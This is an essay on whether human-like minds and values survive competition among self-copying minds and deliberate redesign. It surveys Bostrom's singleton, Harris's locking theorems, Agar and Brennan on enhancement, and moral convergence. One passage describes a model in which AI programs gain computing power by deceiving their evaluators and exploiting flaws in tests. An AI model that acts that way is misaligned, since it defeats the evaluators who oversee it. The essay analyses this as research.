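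At 25 years per generation, 349 generations take about 8,700 years. Minds running on computers could copy themselves much faster, and at one generation a day, they would reach 349 generations in less than a year. So even founders with perfect control over their own descendants could end up with only a tiny minority sharing their values.

The calculation assumes that jokes and music make a mind less productive, and that this stays true for hundreds of generations. Most of the debate is about whether these assumptions are right and whether anyone could intervene.

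### Two ways to lose what we value

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two futures in which competition removes things we care about while technology and intelligence keep advancing.

In the scenario he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, people copy their minds onto computers, and engineers learn to split minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. A copied person might stop doing arithmetic and hire an arithmetic module when needed, then later hire modules for language and even for personal decisions. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so standardising is an advantage. People who still do everything themselves gradually lose out to those who don't. The process could end in a rich, busy society with no conscious members.

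In the All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, minds stay conscious, but love, art, games and friendship no longer help anyone compete. Only work "of a drab and repetitive nature" remains.

Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that stripped-down ways of living will be the fittest, but says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve this. Mental modules might have to fit one another so closely that the most efficient combination is about as complex as a human mind. But our kind of mind may be best only for biological brains, which can't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data.

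The success of human-like minds so far doesn't reassure him, because present conditions are unusual. Few people try to have as many offspring as possible, which would mean donating to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity. The world economy has also long grown faster than the population, so average incomes have risen. But copied minds could double their numbers in days, faster than any economy could grow. Incomes would then fall until most minds could no longer afford to make copies often and had little to spend on things like holidays.

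Art and humour might survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail is evidence of good health because a sick bird could not grow one, and a good joke may likewise be evidence of a healthy brain. Bostrom doubts that this will last. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which minds that copy themselves do not need. Inspection could also replace display. Lenders already rely more on a borrower's bank statements than on expensive clothes, and future minds could let an auditor examine them directly.

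*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) is the transcript of a December 2025 talk on how human values might survive among many competing AI systems. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, takes the talk to suggest that competition might favour affection, play and curiosity in the long run. The commenter disagrees, partly because an AI system that gets more chips can make more copies of itself to pursue more resources. Nobody has observed an economy of minds that copy themselves, so both views are speculative.

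Bostrom also points out that human-like minds could lose a competition in two ways. They might lose what they own and die out, or they might keep it while their share of the whole shrinks. If the human-like minds in the example above grow by 1% per generation, their number will have increased more than 300-fold by the time they make up only 1% of the population. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the other minds would be using resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. Someone who mainly wants human-like minds to survive could accept it, provided that the majority left them and their property alone. Bostrom questions whether human-like minds could prevent the majority from taking everything.

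### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

Error correction could prevent copying mistakes from producing stripped-down minds, but people could still choose to become stripped-down. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would happily give up leisure and make many copies of themselves if it helped them spread. He therefore prefers to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their human interests.

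If rivals without such a tax grow 2% faster per generation, the earlier arithmetic shows that a country with the tax would go from half the world's wealth to only 1% after 232 generations. Governments that foresee this may drop the tax long before then.

Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or even a widely shared moral code that people reliably enforced. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it could adopt a policy that made it less productive without being outcompeted. It would still need to be able to withstand internal challenges.

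Bostrom considers whether human-like minds might survive a war without a singleton. He expects shifting alliances, with minds of every kind on each side. If future minds can prove they are permanently committed to an alliance, human-like minds on the winning side could be safe forever. But the winning alliance would then be a singleton, and the war that produced it would have done great harm. He admits that deliberately creating a singleton is also risky, because an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

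### Futures that nobody chooses

The economist Robin Hanson uses competition to predict what later generations will be like. Because most creatures compete without coordinating, biologists can work out life's rough outlines from physical limits and the theory of selection. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) suggests that the same method might accurately describe our descendants if they also compete without coordinating. Hanson contrasts this with an extreme case in which a strong central government ensures for a million years that all space colonists have nearly the same personality. Humans today are somewhere in between, since we coordinate far more than other animals but have no strong world government.

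Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the uncoordinated outcome an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, so most people would probably have refused the change if asked.

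Competition could have a permanent effect if technology stopped advancing, because whatever was most competitive at that point might remain so. It can also change what people want, so if a later generation gets the chance to stop competing and choose the future, competition will already have influenced its choice. Lewis's dominant age might have full power over its successors and still pass on values that nobody had chosen.

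Rich countries today keep many customs that seem to put them at a disadvantage, which might suggest that competition matters less than it used to. Assadi, drawing on Hanson, argues that this may be temporary. If economic growth reaches a limit and population keeps rising, people may again live near subsistence, as most did before the industrial revolution.

Assadi accepts that a world government could prevent an evolutionary future, but adds two alternatives to Bostrom's singleton. Many separate powers might coordinate, or technology might favour defence so strongly that each group could ignore its rivals. Anyone who thinks an evolutionary future is inevitable without at least one of these conditions can calculate its minimum probability:

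P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

If the three conditions have, for illustration, 50%, 60% and 50% chances of failing, the result is 15%. Getting below 1% requires very optimistic estimates, such as an 80% chance that each condition holds when the ones before it fail. The result is a minimum because a world government only makes it possible to choose the future, and it might choose badly or not try.

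Assadi gives no overall probability that a world government will form. Political units have grown over history from small bands to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. One country might get far enough ahead to conquer the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That figure is too high, because the same gain relative to the rest of the world would take the country only to about 76%. Wealth alone may not be enough to conquer other countries. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A world government would also have to last, because competition could still shape most of the future if the government broke up after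 a million years.

Coordination without a government sometimes works. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves. Rival powers in the future might jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to check nuclear warheads honestly but secretly approved fakes. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material.

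### Programs that design their own successors

Bostrom, Hanson and Assadi argue informally, while Harris proves theorems about a much simpler world. Harris's model is a tree that begins with one program and branches forever. Each program designs successors, with a fixed probability for each possible design, and no design ever appears twice. People decide how much computing power a program's descendants get, but they can't control what it designs. Harris calls this amount of computing power the program's *fitness*. A program with a fitness of 2 leaves twice as many successors as one with a fitness of 1.

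A program's long-run success depends on its *lineage exponent*. If one unit of a program has Z(s) units of descendants after s generations, the exponent is

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows,

which is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies in each generation. Take a lineage whose fitness alternates between 4 and 1. It multiplies by 4 every two generations, so its exponent is 2. A rival with a constant fitness of 2.1 will eventually overtake it, even though the ordinary average of 4 and 1 is 2.5. Some lineages fluctuate so much that this limit doesn't exist, and Harris then works with upper and lower limits.

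Harris proves that no program has a higher exponent than its ancestors. When all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent drops below the original program's ends up with a vanishing share of the population. This can happen even to the branch of a very fit program, if that program designs poor successors.

Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise and may even fall to zero. Harris gives the example of a tree without branches, in which each program designs exactly one successor. Every program could be less fit than the last, and the lineage would still make up the whole population because it has no rivals. Bostrom's singleton can accept lower productivity for the same reason.

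Harris gets a stronger result from a condition called *η-locking*, which requires every program to have a probability of at least η (eta) of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only makes more copies like itself. If the fitness that programs can reach also has a finite upper limit, f*, then the population's mean fitness approaches f*, and locked copies approach 100% of the population.

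Locked copies outcompete unlocked programs because some of the unlocked programs' successors become locked each generation. If η is 10%, even unlocked programs with the highest possible fitness, f*, lose a tenth of their successors to the locked group, so the unlocked group multiplies by at most 0.9f* per generation. Locked copies with a fitness of 0.99f* lose none, so they grow at least 10% faster.

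A population made up almost entirely of locked copies sounds like a world whose values can no longer change. One of Harris's own examples shows that it need not be. In a chain of unlocked programs, fitness rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on, always approaching 1 without reaching it. Each program sends a share η of its successors into a locked line with its own fitness, and the rest become the next program in the chain. (Only shares matter here, so it makes no difference that every fitness is below 1.)

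With η at 10%, the locked line with fitness 0.99 starts at a tenth the size of the one with fitness 0.9. It grows 10% relative to the older line each generation and overtakes it within 25 generations. Later, a line with fitness 0.999 overtakes the 0.99 line. Each locked line's share of the population eventually shrinks towards zero, even though locked lines together make up nearly all of it. Unlocked programs become very rare, but they produce all the lines that replace the old ones.

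If each locked line has different values, the population's values keep changing, though ever more slowly. The hundredth line's advantage over the one before it is only about 0.01% per generation. But if one program reached the maximum and no other matched it, its locked copies would take over permanently. Founders who lock their own lineage therefore fix the world's values only if nobody ever designs anything fitter.

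If fitness has no upper limit, locked copies need not take over. Suppose each new program in the chain is so much fitter than everything before it that its successors soon make up nearly all of the population. Of these successors, 10% belong to a locked line, 10% are a still fitter program, and 80% are a useless design with a fitness of zero. At any late time, about 80% of the population is useless, even though mean fitness grows without limit. Harris proves that under locking, mean fitness must reach arbitrarily high levels, but doesn't know whether it can keep falling back to low ones.

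Harris acknowledges that the model is extremely simplified. Its programs can't communicate, form coalitions, merge their code, or change how they design successors in response to people or rivals. This leaves out the alliances and agreements that Bostrom and Assadi think might limit competition. The model also has only one fitness function, as if a single authority allocated all computing power, whereas competing companies or governments would each face pressure to reward whatever made them more productive.

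The theorems also don't show whether the winning programs are human-like, because that depends on what people reward. People may reward the wrong thing by accident. In one version of the model, programs gain computing power both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. If these two contributions add together and the traits evolve independently, then under locking and bounded fitness both traits rise to the highest levels the programs can reach. Harris suggests that objective tests could reduce selection for deceiving people, although programs might still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests.

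### Could human values use the winning strategy?

Minds with human-like interests could compete by expanding first and enjoying themselves later. They might otherwise lose by spending resources on those interests while their rivals expand. Carl Shulman made this argument in 2012 about a race to settle space, and *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls it the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". Shulman imagines "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with people leading rich, happy lives, competing with rivals who care only about spreading. The Eudaimonians can send out ships just as quickly as their rivals and build the societies they want once there is little left to claim.

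Their ships would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end, but these would take up almost no space. If the instructions slowed them by one part in a trillion, the ships would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. In an endless universe, even this delay would eventually make the Eudaimonians lose nearly everything. In ours, the race ends because the expansion of space puts most galaxies out of reach.

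Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made the argument more general in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Whatever people value, they have reason to survive, gather resources and stop others from taking everything. He thinks evolution has favoured selfish drives because animals don't plan far ahead and can't reliably pass on their values. Human organisations have a similar problem. To last, a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, and their values gradually pull the foundation's back towards those of the general population. If beings could plan for the distant future and choose their successors' values, selection would do little to favour one set of values over another.

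Selection would still favour patience. If two investors start with equal wealth, but one's fortune grows by 4% a year and the other's by only 1% because its owner spends more, the patient investor will be about 19 times as rich after a century. Christiano expects concern for the distant future to gain influence in the same way, and concern for one's own life in the near term to lose it. He welcomes this because he thinks our long-term wishes are mostly altruistic, though he admits that his evidence comes mainly from academics and intellectuals. Even if he is right, competition would weaken many ordinary human motives, such as wanting a comfortable life now.

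In the comments, Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably handle this, but put the chance above 50% and below 90%. A commenter objected that designs with stable values might be too inefficient to survive competition. This is a serious problem for designers who insist on verifying every successor.

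Unreliable copying can also be a disadvantage. Harris describes a biological effect called "survival of the flattest", in which a less fit type wins because its mutated offspring do better than its rival's. If a lineage doubles each generation but passes on its values to only 60% of its successors, the number with those values grows by a factor of 1.2. In a rival lineage that grows by only 50% but passes on its values to 95% of its successors, the factor is about 1.43. The reliable lineage wins if successors with changed values are much less productive. If they are just as productive, the faster lineage takes over, with no particular set of values predominant.

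### Where the reply breaks down

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith distinguishes between workers and the values they serve. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard does the work, but the work serves the parents' values. Carlsmith expects biological humans to become hopelessly uncompetitive at almost all work. Human values could still compete if AI systems did the work and people decided what to do with the proceeds. Most workers might then be stripped-down minds, while human-like minds lived on what those workers earned.

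Carlsmith also thinks people confuse wasteful races with the harder problem of rivals who may not want an agreement. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would prefer fewer weapons, so both gain from a binding agreement. He contrasts this with "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Eudaimonians who copied them would have nothing left to build with, and they couldn't offer the locusts a better deal, because burning resources is what the locusts want.

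The size of the locusts' advantage depends on the physics of space travel and war. If ships soon reach their top speed and defenders can easily hold what they have claimed, burning more fuel gains little. Carlsmith has met people who are confident that defence will win in space, but he does not share their confidence.

The locusts are an extreme case, but Carlsmith lists more familiar ones. Some agents refuse to lie or steal, or have fragile human bodies to protect. Others spend resources on preventing value drift, while careless rivals save those resources. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others. Buhler (2023) examines agents who want to prevent suffering. If expanding through space causes suffering, these agents will turn down opportunities that indifferent rivals accept, so a race to expand selects for indifference.

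How much a handicap shrinks a group's share depends on the size of the handicap and how long the competition lasts. Suppose two groups start at equal size and compete for 100 generations. If the rivals grow 0.1% faster per generation, the handicapped group still has about 48% of the total at the end. It has 12% if they grow 2% faster, and less than 0.01% if they grow 10% faster. If the competition never ends, any constant handicap eventually reduces the group's share to almost nothing.

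## Whether deliberate redesign converges, and whether the result is human

A lineage with no rivals, or one safe enough to ignore them, could redesign itself however it liked. It might remove back pain in one generation and envy in the next. Whether its last members would still be human depends partly on what we mean by "human".

### Five ways to stop being human

The narrowest meaning of "human" is biological. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) discusses the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who defines humans as members of *Homo sapiens*, a population who can breed with each other and not with outsiders. Agar thinks there is a good chance that people with greatly increased abilities would stop breeding with everyone else. Blackford doubts it, because the barriers would be mostly psychological and perhaps no greater than those that already separate cultures and classes. Ageless people might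 marry mainly among themselves, as rich people in Hollywood do, and still belong to the species.

Descendants could also differ from us in their bodies, their way of thinking, their emotional life or their values. These differences need not occur together, as three hypothetical beings illustrate. The first is an emulated person, a computer copy of a woman's brain that is accurate enough to think and feel as she did. The second is a man whose ancestors edited their children's genes for fifty generations, so that he needs no sleep, forgets nothing and never feels jealous. The third is an AI system that learned from human books and developed within a human family.

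| Is it human in its... | Emulated person | Heavily edited descendant | AI raised on human culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species? | No | Yes, if he can have children with unedited people | No |
| Body? | No, unless we count a simulated one | Mostly | No |
| Way of thinking? | Yes, at first | Partly | Partly |
| Emotional life? | Yes, at first | Mostly, but without jealousy | Unknown |
| Values? | Yes, at first | Probably, if he grew up among people | Possibly |

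The emulated woman may change over time. If her computer runs a thousand times faster than a brain, she lives through nearly three years for each day her husband does. The AI system might have values closer to ours than the edited man's are, since it learned them from us. It is much harder to tell whether it has feelings, because a system trained on human writing can describe grief without having felt it.

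Whether a mind is human-like depends on how it feels and thinks, not on its species or body. Unusual values alone don't make a mind unlike a human's, because people already differ so much. Blackford lists a few things that humans have valued throughout history: the security of their own society, some parts of their own flourishing, their kin, and to some degree people outside their group. A mind would have non-human values if it cared about none of these, but not if it merely disagreed with us about politics or religion.

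The word "posthuman" adds to the confusion because a posthuman can still closely resemble a human. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) uses the word for any being with at least one general capacity far beyond what people can now reach without new technology. The capacities it considers are health, thinking, and emotion, which includes enjoying life and responding well to others. By this definition, a woman still fit and active at 170 would be posthuman even if she were otherwise like her neighbours. A mind that had lost its capacity for joy and gained nothing in return would be less human-like than she is, but not posthuman.

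### Fixed but human, open but alien

Whether values can still change is a separate question, and all four combinations are possible.

| | Human-like minds | Minds that are not human-like |
|---|---|---|
| **Values can no longer change** | Endless copies of Stalin, who hold every post and keep his values | Identical "locusts" that want only to spread |
| **Values can still change** | People today | A community of alien minds that keeps revising its aims |

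In MacAskill's example of Stalin copying himself, a Stalin who could never change his mind would be slightly unlike any human who has lived, because ordinary people's attitudes shift a little over the decades. But his regime could let each copy think normally and reset it every few years. Every copy would then be an ordinary human mind, and the population's values would still never change.

The longer a lineage goes without fixing its values, the more chances it has to lose its human-like minds. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of fixing its values, which also preserves its kind of mind, and a 2% chance of permanently losing its human-like minds, and the two never happen in the same generation. Values then become fixed before the human-like minds disappear in only one case out of three. People who want to prevent lock-in and also keep their descendants human-like may therefore have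 to choose, unless they can find a way to keep them human-like without fixing much else.

### Improvements that add up

Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes reaching radical enhancement through moderate steps. Each generation makes a moderate improvement, waits until it has become normal, and then makes another. Many people might accept a slightly longer life or a slightly better memory, though few would agree to become something unrecognisable. If people start with 80 years of life and each generation adds 10%, the tenth improvement brings the figure to 207 years and the twenty-seventh to 1,049. Brennan gives the capacity to live for 1,000 years as one example of a clearly radical enhancement.

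Brennan adds rules to prevent anyone from personally undergoing a radical change. No new enhancement may have more than a moderate effect relative to the person's own baseline, which doctors would measure at age two or later. Children would receive the accumulated earlier enhancements before birth or in infancy, when they have only a basic sense of self and form almost no lasting memories. Under these rules, a lineage could stop being human-like over generations without any member making that change within their own lifetime.

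It would be hard to say when this happened. Brennan compares the problem to the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. We can recognise a heap without knowing which grain made it one, just as we can recognise that telepathy or running at 100 miles an hour would be radical. But a vague boundary is hard to stop at, because no single step obviously crosses it.

Brennan relies on people stopping if the results are bad. Each generation would debate the next enhancement and could refuse it. But earlier enhancements may have changed what people count as bad. Agar calls a change *transformative* if it alters someone's mental or physical characteristics so much that they have good reason to evaluate their experiences, beliefs or achievements very differently. Someone who makes a poor decision by their present standards may therefore be glad of it afterwards. Blackford points out that this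 can also happen to whole countries, when citizens learn to welcome effects of a policy that they would once have rejected.

People often make transformative choices, such as having children, joining the army or training as doctors, knowing that they will come to care about different things. Blackford thinks we can handle these choices because our values already include some openness to changing them. We can also watch other parents and doctors first. Nobody has yet been through radical enhancement, so Blackford compares it to a risky adventure and recommends going slowly. Going slowly reduces the risk of a sudden disaster, but it doesn't prevent the gradual change in standards that makes a long series of individually approved steps so hard to stop.

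There are far more ways to be unlike us than like us, which is a better reason to expect a lineage to move away from the human than changed standards alone. Later generations with different standards might just as well bring back something that earlier ones had removed. Suppose a human-like mind needed 100 traits to stay within their usual range, and each independently had a 95% chance of doing so after a long period of redesign. The chance that all 100 stayed within range would be only 0.6%. This example exaggerates the danger, because a broad pattern can survive the loss of several traits, and people would probably protect the ones they cared about most. But it does show that leaving most human traits alone is not enough if every trait matters.

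### A loop between values and technology

For now, inherited temperament limits how far values can move. In the equation for parents and an anchor, the anchor *c* keeps pulling each generation back. Genetic editing would let people move the anchor too.

Suppose the halfway rule starts with an anchor of 6, and each generation also moves the anchor a tenth of the way towards its own values. If the founders value obedience at 10, their descendants' values run 8, 7.2, 6.88 and so on, while the anchor rises to 6.4, 6.56 and 6.62. The values and the anchor both settle at about 6.67, or at about 5.33 if the founders start at 2. Editing the anchor therefore gives the founders a permanent influence that they did not have when it was fixed.

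Random errors also have permanent effects. If each generation's values also miss their target by one point at random, each miss shifts the level where values would eventually settle by a sixth of a point. After 10,000 generations, that level will typically have moved about 17 points. With a fixed anchor, values would typically have stayed within about 1.2 points of 6. In this version, values drift in no particular direction, and nothing brings them back to the human starting point.

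Jordan argues that technology would tighten an existing feedback loop, in which the forces in a mind produce a state that then acts on those forces. AI could tighten it further. A system that tries to give people what they want has to keep finding out what they want, because the medicines, teaching and entertainment it provides keep changing it. Even a perfectly obedient system could not tell people where to stop if each improvement changed their idea of a good stopping place. Such a loop might still settle, as the example without accidents does, but there is no obvious reason for it to settle on human-like minds.

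### Agar's case for staying close to home

Agar accepts *moderate* enhancement, which raises important abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans, but rejects *radical* enhancement, which goes far beyond that. He bases this on what he calls species relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences that have no value for another. He concludes that we should judge enhancement by human standards, whatever our enhanced descendants might think of it.

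Brennan sets out three losses that Agar fears. The first is a loss of identity, since people with radically enhanced minds might find their old experiences and achievements so dull that they lost their connection to who they used to be. Second, ordinary people might lose status, since beings with much greater abilities could treat them as we treat animals, for instance by using them in medical experiments. Third, ordinary people's activities could become less worthwhile. Scientists would have to accept theories they could never understand, and sports fans would watch feats too far beyond their own abilities to imagine performing.

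Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) of Agar's *Humanity's End* agrees with Agar that we have no evidence that posthumans would share our values, relationships or culture. Humans share some social habits with chimpanzees, but few of us enjoy others, such as picking lice out of each other's hair. Agar argues that those who want radical enhancement must show that they can avoid the bad outcomes he describes.

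Brennan's gradual approach answers the worry about personal identity fairly well, because nobody changes much within a lifetime. It does less for people who refuse enhancement, and Brennan concedes that a mixed society of enhanced and unenhanced people might still develop. Brennan also grants that later generations could become unable to relate to us. Most people are much less interested in *Homo erectus* than in their own species' history, and our descendants might feel the same way about Shakespeare. Brennan considers this loss acceptable for the sake of progress.

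Agar's limit would give redesign an end point only if the limit stayed fixed. He defines moderate enhancement by what is "currently possible for human beings", and each round of enhancement changes what is possible. If every generation measures from its own best athletes and thinkers, they can all obey the rule and still move any distance from today's humans. To prevent this, people would have to measure from the human range at a fixed date, such as 2026, and persuade their descendants to keep using that range. Agar also concedes in *Truly Human Enhancement* that the boundary between moderate and radical enhancement may be somewhat vague.

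In *How going to space changes the debate about radical human enhancement*, Agar (2025) partly retracts his earlier position. He still accepts that radical enhancement may be unwise and immoral for people who stay on Earth, but thinks people who settle in space will need it to survive and thrive. If he is right, how human our descendants remain could depend on where they live.

### Could people make themselves more human?

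Jordan's example of people who make themselves more benevolent illustrates a wider claim that people could strengthen whatever traits they consider most human. Jordan calls the result "superhuman", meaning that such people would have human motives and qualities to a greater degree.

Amplifying the traits people consider human is a real alternative to gradually losing them, because it gives people a reason to protect what they value in themselves. But the result depends on which traits they choose. One family might choose benevolence, another curiosity and a third the will to win, and amplification would then make the three increasingly different. A mind can also become less human-like by having too much of a human trait. Human parents usually care about strangers but care much more about their own children. If each generation made general benevolence 10% stronger and left family love unchanged,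 benevolence would be nearly eleven times as strong after 25 generations. Those parents would be kinder than any human, but most of us would find them very strange, because they might see no reason to comfort their own crying baby before attending to someone else's.

So Jordan's argument works best if people want to amplify a balance of traits, keeping their proportions the same, rather than one or two favourites. But it leaves open who decides on the balance, and different people would give different answers.

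Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive, some way of becoming posthuman could be good for *them*. He sets aside costs, risks and effects on society, and accepts that other posthuman lives would be horrible.

He makes his case partly by describing the change as you would experience it. At first your knee stops hurting, you remember names more easily and you hear more in music. You watch less television, join a jazz band and see less of your old friends from the pub. By your 170th birthday you speak a language that can express thoughts no ordinary human could have, and you play games that combine art, dance and humour. You still love your friends and help people in trouble.

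In this story, greater abilities don't remove human feeling. The person at 170 is posthuman but still human-like in many ways, so Bostrom's two claims can be true even if we want human-like minds to last. However, he chose changes that readers would probably like, and he admits that we can't imagine posthuman life much beyond that point. The story shows that one attractive path exists, but not that people would take it or stop at a point we would still recognise.

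### The reversal test

Some opposition to enhancement may come from attachment to how things are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) gives several examples. In one experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, although random gifts should have left around half of them with the item they liked less. People may grow fond of a mug, so Bostrom and Ord put more weight on other evidence, such as a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% wanted to pay more for the better service.

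To check for this bias in someone who says that safely raising human intelligence would have bad results overall, Bostrom and Ord suggest asking whether safely lowering it would have good ones. Most people will say no. They then have to believe that intelligence is already at or near its best level, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless they can explain it. In a passage that LessWrong's *Reversal test* quotes, Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on people who believe this, but accept that those people can often meet it. Clarke (2020), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord's account of the test needs modifying.

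The test is a good reply to people who object to longer lives or better memories only because they are new. It works less well on whether minds should stay human-like, because that depends on a pattern rather than the amount of one thing. For example, someone might say our capacity for grief is about right because it comes with our capacity for love. That may be wrong, but it is the kind of explanation the test requires.

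Repeating the test can also keep a series of changes going. If people raise intelligence by a tenth, somebody can ask the same question about the new level, and anyone who wants to stay there will need a new reason to stop. The series ends when they find one, such as evidence that further gains would make people miserable. But by then the people judging that reason may have very different ideas about misery from ours.

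### Would different lineages end up in the same place?

If careful thought led everyone to the same values, the starting point would matter much less. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, even under fairly good conditions.

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement is weak evidence that people ultimately want the same things. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks what matters is getting what you want would both start by curing malaria. With enough technology, the first person might turn people into beings in constant, uniform bliss with hardly any wishes left, while the second might give them a great many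 wishes and satisfy them all. Each could think the other had ruined the future. The first person's ideal being might also have a mind nothing like a human's, even though the ideal began with an ordinary human liking for pleasure.

Present agreement may also come partly from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A group that no longer needed its neighbours' trade or goodwill would have less reason to conform.

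Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have so far done very little moral reflection, and they compare reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same place in directions one degree apart will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Reflection may also involve some random turns. People who can alter themselves, or who consult differently trained AI advisers, could diverge much further.

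The spread of democracy and the decline of slavery over the centuries could be evidence that moral views converge, but Moorhouse and MacAskill offer other explanations. The countries that industrialised first may have happened to have liberal values, or those values may suit economies that depend on educated workers. If the second explanation is right, the trend could end once human labour has no economic value. We are also poor judges of how much progress there has been, since we learned our standards from the history we are judging.

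Values could converge if moral realism is true. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, true whatever anyone thinks. Nobody could change these facts, so if sufficiently intelligent beings can discover them, humans, aliens and AI systems might come to agree.

But realism would not guarantee that anyone acts on the facts. Some philosophers think you can sincerely believe you ought to give money away and feel no urge to do it. Others think a moral belief always brings some motivation, but in that case people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid learning the truth. Realism would not keep us human either. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird, even alien. A lineage that followed it might settle on permanent values that we would find repellent.

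If there are no objective moral facts, they see even less reason for everyone to agree. Even two people who both want to maximise happiness have to decide which experiences count as the happiest and what kinds of brain or computer should have them. If there are 20 such questions and the two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they will agree on all 20 only 12% of the time. They may also disagree about how to reflect, such as how far to trust their first intuitions when a simple theory contradicts them.

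Better information would resolve some disputes. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would survive even when everyone was rational, open to new evidence and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts. Nobody knows how many of our present disagreements are fundamental, because nobody has been that well informed. Superintelligent advisers might get us much closer to finding out, but people would have to want their advice, and politicians today mostly choose advisers who already share their outlook. People also might not care what they would conclude after more reflection, just as someone buying a birthday present for their partner might not care that, after a million years of thought, they would have given the money to strangers.

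Even complete agreement about values wouldn't produce one kind of being. Two lineages could both value friendship and knowledge above everything else while one lived in human bodies and the other on computers. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal, whom Blackford discusses, predicted that humanity would split into one group that developed a balanced human life and another that groped its way beyond that life.

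Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest how such groups might compromise. Suppose most people want an improved version of ordinary human life, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible in whatever form produces it. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, and human-like minds could flourish there for as long as the agreement held, even if most minds in the universe were nothing like them.

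## What could justify fixing the values of later generations

An agreement to divide the galaxies between two moral outlooks would bind countless people who had no part in making it. Even if their lives went well, they could ask what right their ancestors had to decide this for them. Founders who fix their descendants' values face a harder version of this question, because they also choose what their descendants will accept as a good answer. Lewis thought people with complete power over human motives could not answer the question even to themselves.

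### Lewis's regress

Lewis's Conditioners know how to produce a dozen conceptions of good in other people, and they have to pick one. They can't base the choice on duty, because they are also deciding whether anyone should go on feeling duty. They can't appeal to the survival of the species either, since they control whether people will care about posterity. Every reason they have rests on a motive they could remove, and any reason for keeping that motive rests on another such motive.

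Lewis rejects the proposal that, because most of us want roughly the same things, such as food, amusement, art and a long life, the Conditioners could design people to enjoy those. He argues that we don't all like the same things and that, even if we did, the Conditioners would need a motive for working hard so that other people could have them.

Lewis thinks the regress can stop in only two places. Conditioners who accept the Tao, his name for traditional morality, have a reason to act, but they are then obeying a morality they did not make. Otherwise they can only follow their strongest impulse, which nobody can expose as unjustified because having an impulse involves no claim that it is justified. Their impulses might happen to be kind, but Lewis doubts that kind impulses would often win without the belief that kindness is good. He guesses that the Conditioners would come to hate the people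 they had conditioned, out of envy that those people still found life meaningful.

The argument's weak step is the inference that someone who can change any of their motives has none. Carlsmith points out that people who love joy can decide not to replace this with a love of suffering, because the change would lead them to fill the world with suffering. They use their present love of joy to choose what they will love in the future. Similarly, someone who could redefine "dog" to mean cats from tomorrow can still talk about dogs today. The Conditioners can therefore have reasons of their own, but those reasons may not be good enough to bind anyone else.

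### What self-knowledge can settle

Jordan agrees with Lewis that we judge our motives by other motives we already have, so nobody can step outside all of them to choose. But he thinks people can do much better than follow the impulse of the moment. The man who wishes he did not like chocolate could find out why he likes it, what part it has played in his life, how the taste evolved, and how his habit affects the environment. His decision would then draw on his whole life and a good understanding of the world.

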